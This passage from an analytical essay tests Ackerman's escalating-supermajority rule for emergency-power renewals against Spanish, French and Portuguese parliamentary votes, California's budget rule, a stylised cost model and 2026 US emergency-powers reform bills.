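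On 22 April the Spanish government still had plenty of support. The conservative People's Party, the main opposition, voted for the third extension, as did the centrist Ciudadanos and the Basque Nationalist Party. Catalan News' *Congress approves state of alarm extension until May 9* (2020) gives the result as 269 to 60, after a debate of almost 11 hours in which opposition parties harshly criticised the government.

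Two weeks later, the official record of the Congreso de los Diputados (2020) shows only 178 votes in favour. The People's Party abstained. By the sixth extension, on 3 June, support was down to 177 votes, with 155 against and 18 abstentions, according to MiraCorredor's *El presidente del Gobierno ha anunciado un nuevo decreto-ley*. The table compares these three votes. "Neither" covers members who abstained or did not take part.

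| Vote | For | Against | Neither | Share of votes cast | Share of all members | Ackerman's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third extension, 22 April | 269 | 60 | 21 | 81.8% | 76.9% | Simple majority |
| Fourth extension, 6 May | 178 | 75 | 97 | 70.4% | 50.9% | Simple majority |
| Sixth extension, 3 June | 177 | 155 | 18 | 53.3% | 50.6% | 60% |

The June vote would have failed whether the rule required 60 per cent of all members (210 votes) or 60 per cent of the votes cast (200), because Sánchez got only 177. The state of alarm would therefore have ended by 7 June instead of 21 June.

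If the law had counted all members, the state of alarm would probably have ended on 24 May, when the fifth extension took effect. Sánchez had wanted that extension to last a month. According to Spain in English (2020), he accepted two weeks to secure the support of Ciudadanos and promised to look for ways of easing the lockdown without a state of alarm after 7 June. Ciudadanos had only ten seats, so his willingness to make these concessions suggests that he probably did not have the 210 votes such a law would have required.

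These results assume the shorter version of the schedule. If the first approval had lasted three months, the 60 per cent step would have started on 21 June, the day the state of alarm ended, so Spain would never have reached it.

The timing fits Ackerman's prediction, because the first wave of the epidemic was receding by May. But a loss of 91 votes in two weeks is too abrupt to be explained by fear gradually fading. Nearly all the lost votes came from one party with about a quarter of the seats. La Marea's *El Congreso amplía el estado de alarma tras la negociación con Ciudadanos* (2020) reports that almost every party attacked Sánchez for failing to communicate with them during the crisis, and that the People's Party was especially harsh. This complaint was about how he governed and would have been just as valid at the height of the epidemic.

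Catalan separatist parties had another reason to vote against extending the state of alarm, because it concentrated power in Madrid. Junts per Catalunya and the far-right party Vox opposed both the 6 May extension and the one on 22 April, when the danger was greater, so at least some of the votes against had little to do with whether the danger had passed.

### France has few opponents and many absentees

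The Assemblée nationale, France's 577-member lower house, approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6 on 19 November 2015, six days after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. During the debate, a conservative member, Jean-Charles Taugourdeau, warned that after the next attack people would blame members of parliament for not doing what was needed.

The table shows all six votes. In this one, "neither" also includes a few vacant seats.

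| Vote | For | Against | Neither | Share of votes cast | Share of all members | Ackerman's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2015 | 551 | 6 | 20 | 98.9% | 95.5% | Simple majority |
| 16 February 2016 | 212 | 31 | 334 | 87.2% | 36.7% (fails) | 60% |
| 19 May 2016 | 46 | 20 | 511 | 69.7% (fails) | 8.0% (fails) | 80% |
| 19 July 2016 | 489 | 26 | 62 | 95.0% | 84.7% | 80% |
| 13 December 2016 | 288 | 32 | 257 | 90.0% | 49.9% (fails) | 80% |
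| 6 July 2017 | 137 | 13 | 427 | 91.3% | 23.7% (fails) | 80% |

If the threshold had been a share of all members, renewal would have failed at the second vote and the emergency would have ended on 26 February 2016. Renewal would have needed 347 votes, and it got 212. The Assemblée nationale's *Articles, amendements et annexes* (2016) for the day of the vote shows that only 12 of the 483 members from the governing Socialists and the conservative Republicans voted against. Most of the others stayed away from a vote that the government was certain to win.

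If only votes cast count, the emergency survives the February vote but fails on 19 May, so it ends on 26 May, 194 days after it began. This matches Ackerman's prediction of an end within six to eight months, but mostly because attendance happened to be low. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Articles, amendements et annexes* (2016) for 19 May, 68 members took part. With 20 votes against, the government needed 80 in favour to reach 80 per cent, 34 more than it got. It could easily have found them among the more than 400 Socialists and Republicans who had not voted.

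If the first approval had lasted three months, the threshold that day would have been 70 per cent, and the renewal would have failed by one vote. Seventy per cent of 66 votes is 46.2, so the government would have needed 47 votes, and it had 46. Jean-Michel Clément, a Socialist recorded as voting against, said afterwards that he had meant to vote in favour.

Attendance could also change within a single debate. When the Assembly debated the fifth extension in December 2016, 135 members voted on a motion to reject the bill outright, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Scrutin public no 1360*, while 325 voted on the bill itself. Even with the higher turnout, the 288 votes in favour, listed in the Assemblée nationale's *Scrutin public no 1362*, were one short of an absolute majority.

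### Who changed their minds?

A few French members behaved as Ackerman expected. In November 2015 André Chassaigne, who led a small group of Communists and their allies, said his group would vote for the emergency because the situation was extremely grave, but that it should last no longer than three months. In February he and eight others in the group voted against extending it again. The Greens announced 15 votes for the first extension and three against. In February they cast two for and eight against.

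The number of votes against rose from six to 31 in the first three months, but never went above 32 in the following year and a half. At Ackerman's top step, it would take 116 refusals in an assembly of 577 to end an emergency. His rule depends on members continuing to change sides as the months pass, but in France those who switched did so at the first opportunity.

The sixth vote adds little evidence on whether support fell, because French voters had elected a new Assembly in June 2017. The new Assembly approved this last extension by 137 votes to 13, according to The Connexion's *France to remain in a state of emergency*. By then the government was preparing to put some of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

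### The vote after the attack in Nice

By the summer of 2016, President François Hollande was ready to let the emergency end. Then, on 14 July, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Five days later the Assembly took up a bill to extend the emergency by six months and passed it at first reading by 489 votes to 26 (Assemblée nationale, *Prorogation de l'état d'urgence*). The Senate debated the final text, a compromise between the two houses, on 21 July (Sénat, *Projet de loi prorogeant l'application de la loi n° 55-385*, 2016).

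The Nice vote supports Ackerman's view that an emergency could win 80 per cent again after another devastating attack. It was the only one of the five votes after the first to reach 80 per cent of all members.

Between May and July, the votes in favour rose by 443, while those against went from 20 to 26. The attack brought more members to the chamber who had supported the emergency all along, or at least had not opposed it, but it changed few opponents' minds. Of the nine members of Chassaigne's group who had voted against in February, seven did so again and the other two abstained.

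If the emergency had lapsed in February or May, France would have spent two to five months under ordinary law and then needed a new declaration after the Nice attack. Under the strictest reading of the de-escalation rule, that declaration could have required 80 per cent, or 462 votes. The government won 27 more than that in this vote, so it would probably have met the threshold. The state of emergency was in force when the attack happened, so no one can say that a lapse would have exposed the country to it.

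### An opposition that wanted more

Ackerman expects the need for opposition votes to make an emergency milder, but in France the largest opposition party wanted a harsher one. In February 2016 Éric Ciotti and other Republicans proposed extending the emergency by six months instead of three. In May they proposed six months instead of two, and in July a year instead of six months.

In May the government had softened the emergency by dropping the power to search homes without a judge's permission. More than 150 Republicans signed an amendment to restore that power, but it received only 17 votes in the thinly attended chamber. In December the Republicans cast 134 votes for the extension, more than the Socialists' 119.

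An escalator would have made these Republicans indispensable at the 70 per cent step, which required 404 votes. Without their 196 seats, the rest of the Assembly had at most 381 votes, enough for the 60 per cent step only. That total included the Greens and the Communists, so the Socialists could not have closed the gap by making concessions to them. To win the Republicans' votes for renewal in the spring of 2016, the government might have had to bring back the searches it had just given up.

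Whether the rule makes emergency powers milder depends on the demands of the opposition party whose votes the government needs. In Spain, that party wanted shorter extensions and a quicker return to normal, and Sánchez had to offer both.

Portugal is a simpler case because its two largest parties agreed. After the 2019 election, the governing Socialists had 108 of the 230 seats and the Social Democrats, the main opposition, had 79, for a combined 187, or 81 per cent. The Social Democrats generally supported renewals of the state of emergency in 2020 and 2021. The first of Portugal's two COVID-19 emergencies lasted about six weeks, too short to reach the 60 per cent step. The second ran from November 2020 to the end of April 2021, long enough to reach the 70 per cent step, which requires 161 votes. Ackerman's schedule would not have ended either emergency as long as the two parties voted together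 and their members attended.

### How would members have voted under the schedule?

All these results come from applying one rule to votes that members cast under another. In reality, the rule would have changed the votes.

The low French turnouts are the clearest example. A government that needs 347 votes, or 60 per cent of all members, tells its members to attend, and a party that supports the emergency does not let 90 or 100 of its members stay away. So few Socialists and Republicans opposed the emergency in February 2016 that it would almost certainly have passed the 60 per cent step. The table shows it failing, which is the least believable result in this exercise.

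Abstentions are harder to interpret. On 6 May 2020 the People's Party could show its displeasure with Sánchez without ending the lockdown, because Spain's rule does not count abstentions. If the threshold had been a share of all members, the party would have had to choose between supporting a prime minister it distrusted and taking the blame if infections rose again. It might well have supported him in return for concessions, so the 178 votes he received probably understate the support he could have found.

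There is also a bias in the other direction. Some of the members who cast the 551 votes of November 2015 may have hesitated if theirs had been the deciding vote. Under an escalating threshold, the votes of such members would matter more with each renewal. They cannot be counted from French roll calls, because no extension in France was ever at risk of failing.

Research on public opinion helps only a little. Political scientists call a surge of support for leaders in a sudden crisis a rally effect, and they usually look for it in opinion polls. Polls may show how quickly voters lose their fear, but members of parliament mostly vote with their parties, whose leaders consider more than voters' fear. The People's Party suddenly changed its vote, while the French Republicans made no comparable change. The strategies of the two parties explain this more easily than a general law about how fear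 fades.

The Spanish votes are the more useful guide to an escalator's effects, because Sánchez's minority government already needed its opponents' votes. It negotiated with Ciudadanos and the Basque Nationalists up to the last minute before the May votes. Kazinform's *Spanish parliament approves sixth extension of State of Alarm* reports that for the sixth extension it offered a "lighter" state of alarm with more power for the regions. A rising threshold would put a majority government in much the same position after two or three months. Spain's experience suggests that such a government would reduce its demands rather than lose a vote, so an escalator might mainly change the terms of an emergency and move its end date less than the tables imply.

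Sánchez also had an alternative to renewing the emergency. He announced a decree-law to govern what he called the "new normality" from 21 June. If he had expected to lose a vote in May, he could have brought the decree-law forward, and some of the restrictions would have continued under it.

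## Does the rule give obstructive minorities too much power?

Ackerman's schedule eventually requires 80 percent of legislators to approve each renewal, so 21 members of a 100-member legislature can end emergency powers that the other 79 think necessary. Some of the 21 may believe the danger has passed, while others may want to humiliate the government or win money for their region. If terrorists then strike again, voters can punish the 21 at the next election, but only after people have died.

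Ackerman presents a vote of 79 to 21 as a success because the 21 are right in his example, but they would have the same power if they were wrong. He prefers an escalator to Poland's fixed time limit because the escalator makes emergencies hard to sustain "without preventing an overwhelming majority from responding effectively" to events. Yet most people would call 79 out of 100 an overwhelming majority.

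The objection is strong at 80 per cent but much weaker at 60 or 70 per cent, where blocking renewal takes many more members. Its strength also depends on what the emergency powers are and how quickly the legislature can correct a mistake.

### Three separate harms

The most serious harm would be ending a state of emergency while it is still needed. Cole raised this objection to Ackerman's scheme, and Ackerman himself saw that a censored opposition might end an emergency just to regain its freedom to speak. A party can also have reasons to refuse renewal that have little to do with the danger. Spain's Catalan separatists, for example, objected more to Madrid's control than to the lockdown.

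A minority can also demand unrelated favours, such as a tax break or a new road, in exchange for its votes. In 2010 Californians voted on Proposition 25, which proposed abolishing the two-thirds majority that their legislature needed to pass a budget. According to its text, which appears in Ballotpedia's *California Passing the Budget On Time Act (2010)*, party leaders had used the requirement to "leverage special interest concessions". In an emergency, this threat is worst when the danger is real, because a government that badly needs the powers will concede the most to get them. Bargaining over the powers themselves does not cause this harm. Ackerman hoped governments would make concessions of that kind, as Sánchez did when he shortened an extension to win the votes of Ciudadanos.

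The third harm is that voters no longer know whom to blame. The Los Angeles Times editorial on Proposition 25, *Yes, and no*, argued that the two-thirds requirement protected both parties from blame. The majority could blame a late budget on obstruction, and the minority had little reason to compromise because it expected the public to blame the majority. This is awkward for Ackerman, who wants a single vote on all the emergency powers so that voters can see who is responsible.

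When a renewal fails, the roll call shows who refused to support it, so responsibility for ending the powers is fairly clear. When the opposition agrees to renew, responsibility is less clear because both sides share the blame for any abuses, and a voter who wants the emergency to end may have no large party to vote for.

### Is a simple majority fairer?

The political scientist Melissa Schwartzberg (2011), in *Should Progressive Constitutionalism Embrace Popular Constitutionalism?*, sets out the democratic case against supermajorities. She starts from a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952. May showed that when a group chooses between two options, only simple majority rule meets four conditions:

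- It always produces a result.
- It treats all voters alike, whoever they are.
- It gives neither option an advantage.
- It responds to every change of mind, so that a single vote can break a tie.

An 80 per cent requirement fails the third condition. In a legislature of 100, continuing an emergency takes 80 votes and ending it takes 21 refusals, so each refusal has nearly the weight of four votes in favour. Schwartzberg adds that an advantage for one option can become an advantage for particular people, because existing law always benefits some people more than others. In an emergency, a bias towards ordinary law favours people the police would otherwise detain, while a bias towards renewal favours those who feel safer when the police can detain suspects.

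Schwartzberg discusses the philosopher Charles Beitz, who thinks supermajority requirements can still be fair because they make it harder to pass decisions that damage people's interests and rights. She replies that a minority can just as easily block a law that would protect the majority's rights. A supermajority requirement will therefore do more harm than good unless the existing law is better than what would replace it.

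She also criticises the legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who argue that such requirements improve legislation by filtering out laws that can win a majority but not a supermajority. In her view they offer no independent way to tell whether those laws are bad, so their argument is circular.

Schwartzberg writes about constitutional amendments, where the existing law may protect an old injustice. Her exception for cases where the existing law is good fits emergencies better, because when an emergency ends, the country returns to laws that earlier majorities passed and that 51 members can still change.

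A separate reason to distrust a narrow vote for detention without the usual evidence is that most of the members who vote for it, and most of their voters, will never be detained. This is the best argument for requiring a supermajority, but it is much weaker for flood relief or medical supplies, where few people would lose their freedom. Even for detention it is not conclusive, because people also have a right to life, and some could die if the powers ended.

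Schwartzberg would get the benefits of a supermajority by holding several votes in sequence instead. She argues that time and deliberation make constitutions stable, and that a country can secure both this way. Colombia provides some evidence that time matters. Rogers and Bisarya, in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*, report that public support for an important referendum there fell from 81 to 46 per cent while the opposition was slowing the president's plans.

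Renewal by simple majority already requires the legislature to vote repeatedly. A rising threshold adds a check on a government whose own members will vote for every renewal, however long the legislature deliberates.

A high threshold may also change what a government asks for. In *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, the legal scholar Michael Gilbert imagines three legislators who want to raise a 1 per cent tax to 2, 10 and 20 per cent respectively. By majority vote they may choose 10 per cent, but if they must be unanimous, they can agree only to a small rise, such as to 2 per cent, because the most cautious legislator has to accept it.

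If members differ over how much power the government should have, a supermajority rule may let a minority reduce emergency powers without ending them. A government that needs 80 votes must propose powers that the 80th most willing member prefers to ordinary law. This depends on the minority wanting the government to have less power, which the French Republicans did not.

### Would repeated votes make members more extreme?

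A minority veto protects nobody if the minority gives way. Tribe and Gudridge feared that the minority might do so, and that an escalating supermajority requirement might even make this more likely. They relied on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's synthesis of research on how groups make decisions.

Sunstein describes cascades, in which people suppress their own doubts after hearing one colleague after another take the same side, because they suspect that the others know more or because they fear for their reputations. He also describes group polarisation, in which people who already largely agree move towards a more extreme version of their shared view. Tribe and Gudridge cite him for the claim that repeated deliberation and supermajority requirements may each increase polarisation.

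Suppose a renewal requires 80 votes, and 72 members support it, 16 oppose it and 12 are undecided. The government needs eight of the 12, so it puts all its pressure on them. Each one who gives in leaves the others more exposed, and the last few may find it very hard to refuse. Alternatively, the two camps may grow so hostile that the undecided members split evenly and the renewal fails.

Either result would trouble Tribe and Gudridge, even if it did not change the legislature's decision. Ackerman wants the votes to reassure the public that its representatives are weighing the powers carefully, and a visible cascade would make the public doubt this. If undecided members join a cascade, the minority is too weak to end a needless emergency, whereas if the legislature splits into hostile camps, the minority may use its veto to end a necessary one.

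Tribe and Gudridge accepted that legislators might be harder to sway than other people, and that Ackerman's opposition-led committees might bring enough disagreement into the debate to prevent a stampede. They concluded that nobody could know this in advance.

Ackerman replied that Sunstein's research on juries is weak evidence about politicians. Jurors have no experience of such decisions and spend days shut in a room together, whereas politicians go to many meetings a day and hear competing arguments at all of them. Politicians do sometimes pander to public feeling, but they do so deliberately.

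He also cited Alexander Hamilton, who argued in *The Federalist* that bad motives are less likely to win over two-thirds of both houses than a bare majority. Congress needs a two-thirds vote to override a presidential veto, and nobody proposes lowering that requirement on the grounds that it pressures members into overriding vetoes. Ackerman even found support in Sunstein's other work, which suggests that frightened people focus on how terrible an attack would be and ignore how unlikely it is. Many politicians will follow their frightened voters, so he wants a rule that lets a few with stronger nerves or calmer constituents hold out.

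The comparison with vetoes is good evidence that a high threshold does not usually cause a stampede. But a veto override is a single vote at a fixed threshold, and Tribe and Gudridge were worried about repeated votes at a rising threshold. They also pointed out that Sunstein had applied his findings to constitutional design, so Ackerman could not dismiss those findings as relevant only to juries.

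The French votes of 2015 to 2017 provide a little more evidence. The number of opponents rose after the first vote and never returned to its initial level, so there was no sign of doubters going along with the majority. However, the government needed only a simple majority, so it had no reason to put pressure on the last few opponents.

Ackerman admitted that his veto would work only if a significant minority of voters supported the members who used it. This also limits obstruction, because 21 members who block a renewal for selfish reasons will need voters to forgive them.

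### What does each mistake cost?

A higher threshold prevents some needless renewals but also ends some emergency powers while the country still needs them. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

Suppose that each renewal lasts one month. A needless month of emergency powers does 10 units of harm, mainly to people detained or confined for no good reason. A month without powers that the country really needs does 60. Suppose also that members vote as follows (all these numbers are invented):

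| | 60 per cent threshold | 80 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of renewal if the danger has passed | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of a lapse if the danger is real | 2% | 12% |

If the danger has passed, the higher threshold cuts the chance of a needless renewal by 40 percentage points, which reduces the average loss by 4 units. If the danger is real, the threshold raises the chance of a wrongful lapse by 10 percentage points, which increases the average loss by 6 units.

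Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. The higher threshold is worthwhile if 4(1 − *p*) is greater than 6*p*, that is, if *p* is below 40 per cent. The next table shows the expected harm from each rule.

| Probability that the danger is real | 60 per cent threshold | 80 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.42 | 3.42 |
| 40% | 4.68 | 4.68 |
| 70% | 2.94 | 5.94 |

The general formula for the break-even probability is

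*p*\* = *aN* / (*aN* + *bL*)

Here *N* is the harm from a needless month of emergency, and *L* is the harm from a wrongful lapse. The higher threshold lowers the chance of a needless renewal by *a* and raises the chance of a wrongful lapse by *b*.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a wrongful lapse does 240 units of harm instead of 60, the break-even probability falls from 40 to 14 per cent. It falls just as far if the harm stays at 60 but obstruction quadruples the added risk of a wrongful lapse. A country with a reckless opposition should therefore be as wary of an 80 per cent threshold as one facing a far deadlier threat.

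A disciplined government has the opposite effect. If it can always win 60 per cent, every needless renewal passes at that threshold, so the higher threshold prevents 70 in 100 of them instead of 40. But no wrongful lapse happens at 60 per cent, so the higher threshold adds 12 points to that risk instead of 10. The break-even probability rises to 49 per cent.

This also explains why the threshold should rise over time. Just after an attack, *p* is high and a demanding threshold does more harm than good. If the danger fades, *p* eventually falls below the break-even point. Ackerman's timetable assumes this happens within about six months. That may be reasonable when the police are arresting members of a terrorist group, but it is less reasonable for an epidemic.

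The harm from a wrongful lapse depends largely on how quickly the legislature can correct it. If the legislature could restore the powers within about a week, the harm might be 15 units instead of 60, and the break-even probability would rise to 73 per cent. Ackerman's de-escalation rule stops a government from evading a lost vote, but it also makes a wrongful lapse harder to correct, because a new emergency would need 80 per cent support for the next two months. An exception for a new large-scale attack would reduce the problem.

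### California's two-thirds budget

California's old budget rule is useful evidence because it gave a legislative minority a veto every year for decades. A budget needed the votes of 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members, according to the California Budget & Policy Center, so 14 senators or 27 Assembly members could block it.

Budgets were usually late. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *California's Proposition 25 would have majority rule on budgets* (2010) reports that since 1980 the legislature had met its 15 June deadline only five times and finished by 1 July, when the financial year begins, only ten times. In 2008 it did not pass a budget until 16 September.

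That year the Democrats held 63 per cent of the Senate and 60 per cent of the Assembly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allow a majority budget vote at last*. They were therefore about two senators and six Assembly members short of two-thirds. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2009), which advises the legislature on the state's finances, noted that some recent budget measures had passed with the minimum number of votes. In such a vote, any one supporter can defeat the measure by changing sides, and so can ask for something in return for their support.

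Proposition 25 passed with 55.1 per cent of the vote and let the legislature approve the budget by a simple majority. The next budget, in June 2011, was only the sixth in 25 years to pass before the financial year began. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposition 25 proves its worth* (2011) credited the new rule, because the Democrats no longer had to spend the summer buying Republican votes with local spending projects. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Prop. 25, allowing legislative majority vote to pass California budget* (2010) reports that opponents had warned the measure would remove an important check on the Democrats.

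The threshold was probably not the only cause of the delays. Capitol Weekly's *Political peril looms in...*, written during the 2008 dispute, said that passing a budget had been almost routine for most of the seven decades the two-thirds rule had applied, and blamed an unusually bitter political climate. Carole Uhlaner, a political scientist quoted in UC Irvine's *California dream deferred* (2009), also blamed legislative term limits and the state's many ballot measures.

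Other things changed besides the threshold. Proposition 25 also cut legislators' pay by a total of about $50,000 for each day a budget was late, according to the ballot archive of UC Law SF (2010). In January 2011, a Democratic governor, Jerry Brown, replaced a Republican.

Two other states had similar rules, but in both, one party was large enough to meet the threshold alone. In Arkansas, many spending bills needed three-quarters of the votes, and the Democrats held 77 per cent of the Senate and 75 per cent of the lower house. The three states suggest that a minority veto causes the most trouble when the majority is a few votes short and the parties are hostile. A government with 65 or 75 seats out of 100 would often be in that position under Ackerman's schedule.

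The evidence on concessions in budget votes applies only partly to emergency renewals. A budget covers everything the state pays for, so it is easy to add a project for a wavering member's district. A vote on emergency powers offers fewer such opportunities, especially if the law forbids unrelated clauses, though a government could still privately promise something in its next budget.

Holding out for a concession is also much riskier with an emergency renewal than it was with California's budget. California could not go long without a budget, so the minority knew that one would eventually pass and could safely wait for a better offer. If a minority blocks an emergency renewal, the powers end at once, and its members may be blamed for the next attack. This should make pure obstruction rarer than it was in California, but it may also frighten some members into approving renewals that they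 think unnecessary.

Illinois had a budget rule closer to an escalating supermajority requirement. A simple majority could pass the budget until 1 June, after which it took three-fifths. The majority party could avoid the higher threshold by finishing early. A government facing escalating thresholds for renewing an emergency would have a similar reason to ask for a very long extension while the threshold was still low, so the law needs to limit the length of each extension.

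### How to limit the veto

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold more slowly, for example every three months instead of every two. That would help if the danger was fading slowly, but 21 members would eventually have the same veto. A government that did not need the powers could also keep them for longer.

A lower ceiling deals with the veto more directly. In the invented example, suppose that a 70 per cent threshold would allow 45 per cent of needless renewals and cause a wrongful lapse 5 per cent of the time. Moving from 60 to 70 per cent would then be worthwhile if the probability of real danger was below 58 per cent, but moving from 70 to 80 would be worthwhile only if it was below 26 per cent. The second step prevents fewer needless renewals than the first, and it causes more wrongful lapses because 21 obstructive members are easier to find than 31. These numbers may not hold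 for real legislatures, but drafters should justify each step separately, and the last is the hardest to justify.

Another remedy is to require the highest majorities only for the most harmful powers. Say a needless month of mass detention does 30 units of harm, a needless month of checkpoints does 2, and wrongly losing either power does 60. The break-even probability is then 67 per cent for detention and 12 per cent for checkpoints, so an 80 per cent threshold could make sense for detention but be much too high for checkpoints.

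Ackerman's objection to separate votes applies mainly to a long list of powers that members could divide up as they pleased. A law that fixed just two groups of powers before any emergency began would be much easier to follow.

Rogers and Bisarya warn that supermajorities can let a small minority overrule a lasting majority, and that voters who see their government achieve nothing may turn to leaders who promise to ignore the rules. They would let the opposition examine, publicise and delay a government's plans, but not veto them. In Sweden, for example, ten members of parliament can force a 12-month pause on laws that affect certain fundamental rights.

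A right of delay works badly for emergency renewals, because the powers expire if no vote takes place. Ten members could end the emergency by postponing the vote, a far stronger veto than Ackerman's. If the powers continued during the delay, the delay would only help the government. A better option would be to let a simple majority extend the powers once, for perhaps 14 days, after a failed renewal. The minority could still end the emergency, but the majority would have time to offer narrower powers or prepare ordinary legislation.

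Ackerman also proposed giving the opposition control of committees, which avoids this problem because members get information but cannot block anything. Rogers and Bisarya acknowledge that such rights may do little against a majority determined to get its way. Opposition control of committees is therefore useful alongside a rising threshold, but would not replace it well.

Rogers and Bisarya also describe rules that require some support from the opposition. Thailand's constitution, for example, can be amended only with the consent of 20 per cent of the opposition. The table applies the same share to emergency renewals in a legislature of 100, assuming every government member votes in favour.

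| Government seats | Opposition seats | Refusals needed to block renewal at 80 per cent | Refusals needed if 20 per cent of the opposition must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 21 | 37 |
| 65 | 35 | 21 | 29 |
| 81 | 19 | Impossible | 16 |

Under the consent rule, a small group cannot block a renewal unless most of the opposition joins it. A government with 55 seats needs only nine opposition votes, compared with 25 under an 80 per cent threshold. The rule also restrains a government with 81 seats, which could meet Ackerman's highest threshold without any opposition votes.

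The weakness of requiring opposition votes is that the law has to define the opposition. A governing party could encourage a friendly small party to stay outside the coalition and provide the necessary votes. If the government held 65 seats, seven members from that party would be enough. Drafters could make this harder by requiring consent from at least two opposition parties, but then a small party might be able to block a renewal that every larger party supported.

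## Can an ordinary law bind later legislatures to a supermajority?

An ordinary law can set rising thresholds for renewing an emergency, but a later legislature can usually repeal that law by a simple majority. A constitution can fix the thresholds more firmly because it ranks above ordinary laws. Lawyers disagree about whether a legislature may entrench its own laws by requiring more than a simple majority to change them.

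In 2019, the British Parliament bypassed a supermajority requirement set by an ordinary law. Under an Act of 2011, a motion for an early election needed the votes of two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons, or 434 of 650. The government's motion on 28 October 2019 got only 299. The next day, the Commons passed a short bill that set an election date regardless of the 2011 Act. The bill got 438 votes, but a simple majority would have been enough.

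The question is harder in the United States, which has a written constitution that says little about the majority needed to pass a law.

### Who needs a supermajority now?

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency alone and renew it every year by notice. Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers* (2023) explains that a declaration unlocks powers in more than 130 provisions of law, including powers to shut down communications facilities and seize private property. The act originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional. To end an emergency, Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

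Special procedures let a simple majority in each house reach a final vote on ending an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). But a president who wants to keep the emergency will veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto. In 2019 the House and the Senate, which voted 59 to 41, passed a resolution to end the emergency that President Donald Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed it, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds.

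The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, counted 51 active emergencies on 5 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers*, 2026). The oldest, concerning Iran, has lasted 47 years. Congress's official record for that day lists four more renewals, although the House sat for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds (Bureaucracy Times, *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook*, 2026).

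The table compares the present rule with two alternatives, assuming that all 100 senators and 435 representatives vote.

| Rule | Support the president needs to continue an emergency | Who can end it against the president's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | 34 senators or 146 representatives, to sustain a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
| Expiry, with approval by simple majority | 50 senators, plus the vice president's casting vote, and 218 representatives | 51 senators or 218 representatives |
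| Ackerman's top step | 80 senators and 348 representatives | 21 senators or 88 representatives |

An escalator would shift the supermajority requirement from an emergency's opponents to its supporters. In 2019 the 41 senators who backed Trump's emergency were enough to sustain his veto, but they would have been too few to win even a simple-majority vote to continue it.

### Bills before Congress in 2026

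The reform bills now before Congress would make emergencies expire but would not require a supermajority to renew them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, and would need new approval every year. Congress would also vote on the president's list of requested powers, and members could strike individual ones, which Ackerman's single vote would not allow. If Congress refused approval, the president could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of that term.

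The bill exempts emergencies that use only the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. Steve Cohen, a Democrat who sponsors the bill with the Republican Chip Roy, complained that an emergency from Jimmy Carter's presidency was still in effect. But that emergency, which concerns Iran, rests on the 1977 law, so the president could probably keep renewing it alone. The text is not entirely clear, because another clause applies the new renewal votes to existing emergencies without repeating the exemption.

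Cohen and Roy reintroduced the bill on 20 August 2026, according to *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, 2026). Earlier versions had support from both parties but never became law. A Senate committee approved one by 11 to 2 in 2019, the House passed similar reforms in 2021 as part of a larger bill, and a House committee approved another version in September 2024.

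Cohen had introduced a separate bill in June 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025). Under it, an emergency would expire after 20 days on which Congress sits, so a long recess would prolong the emergency. Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* shows no action since the House sent the bill to committees the day after its introduction. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

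The legal scholar Ilya Somin (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that presidents have too often treated these powers as blank cheques. According to EconoTimes, he would shorten the initial period to 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, after which the emergency would end unless Congress passed a new law to continue it. That is close to the one or two weeks Ackerman would allow, but Somin's proposal, as reported, has no rising threshold.

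None of these plans faces the objection to entrenchment. Congress often gives laws an expiry date, and a later Congress can renew them by an ordinary vote. The constitutional dispute arises only when a law requires a supermajority for renewal.

### Ackerman's argument from habeas corpus

The American constitution allows the government to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, only when public safety requires it during a rebellion or invasion. Ackerman's detention power would amount to a temporary and partial suspension.

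Ackerman saw no difficulty in the two-month expiry dates, since Congress had already put a four-year limit on parts of the USA PATRIOT Act. There were also two older precedents for time limits, though neither involved a supermajority. In 1788 New York's convention on the new constitution proposed a limit of about six months on any suspension of habeas corpus. In 1871 Congress let President Ulysses Grant suspend habeas corpus to fight the Ku Klux Klan, but only until the end of its next regular session.

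The rising thresholds were harder to defend. The Constitution does not expressly state that a simple majority can pass a law, though the framers assumed this. The original text requires a supermajority in seven special cases, such as approving treaties and overriding vetoes, and later amendments added two more. If that list is complete, Congress cannot add to it by statute.

Ackerman is generally suspicious of such additions, because they let one temporary majority bind the next. In the 1990s he campaigned against a plan by Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, to require a 60 per cent vote there for tax increases. He also represented members who challenged the rule in court. The judges ruled that the members had no standing to sue, although one dissenter would have struck the rule down.

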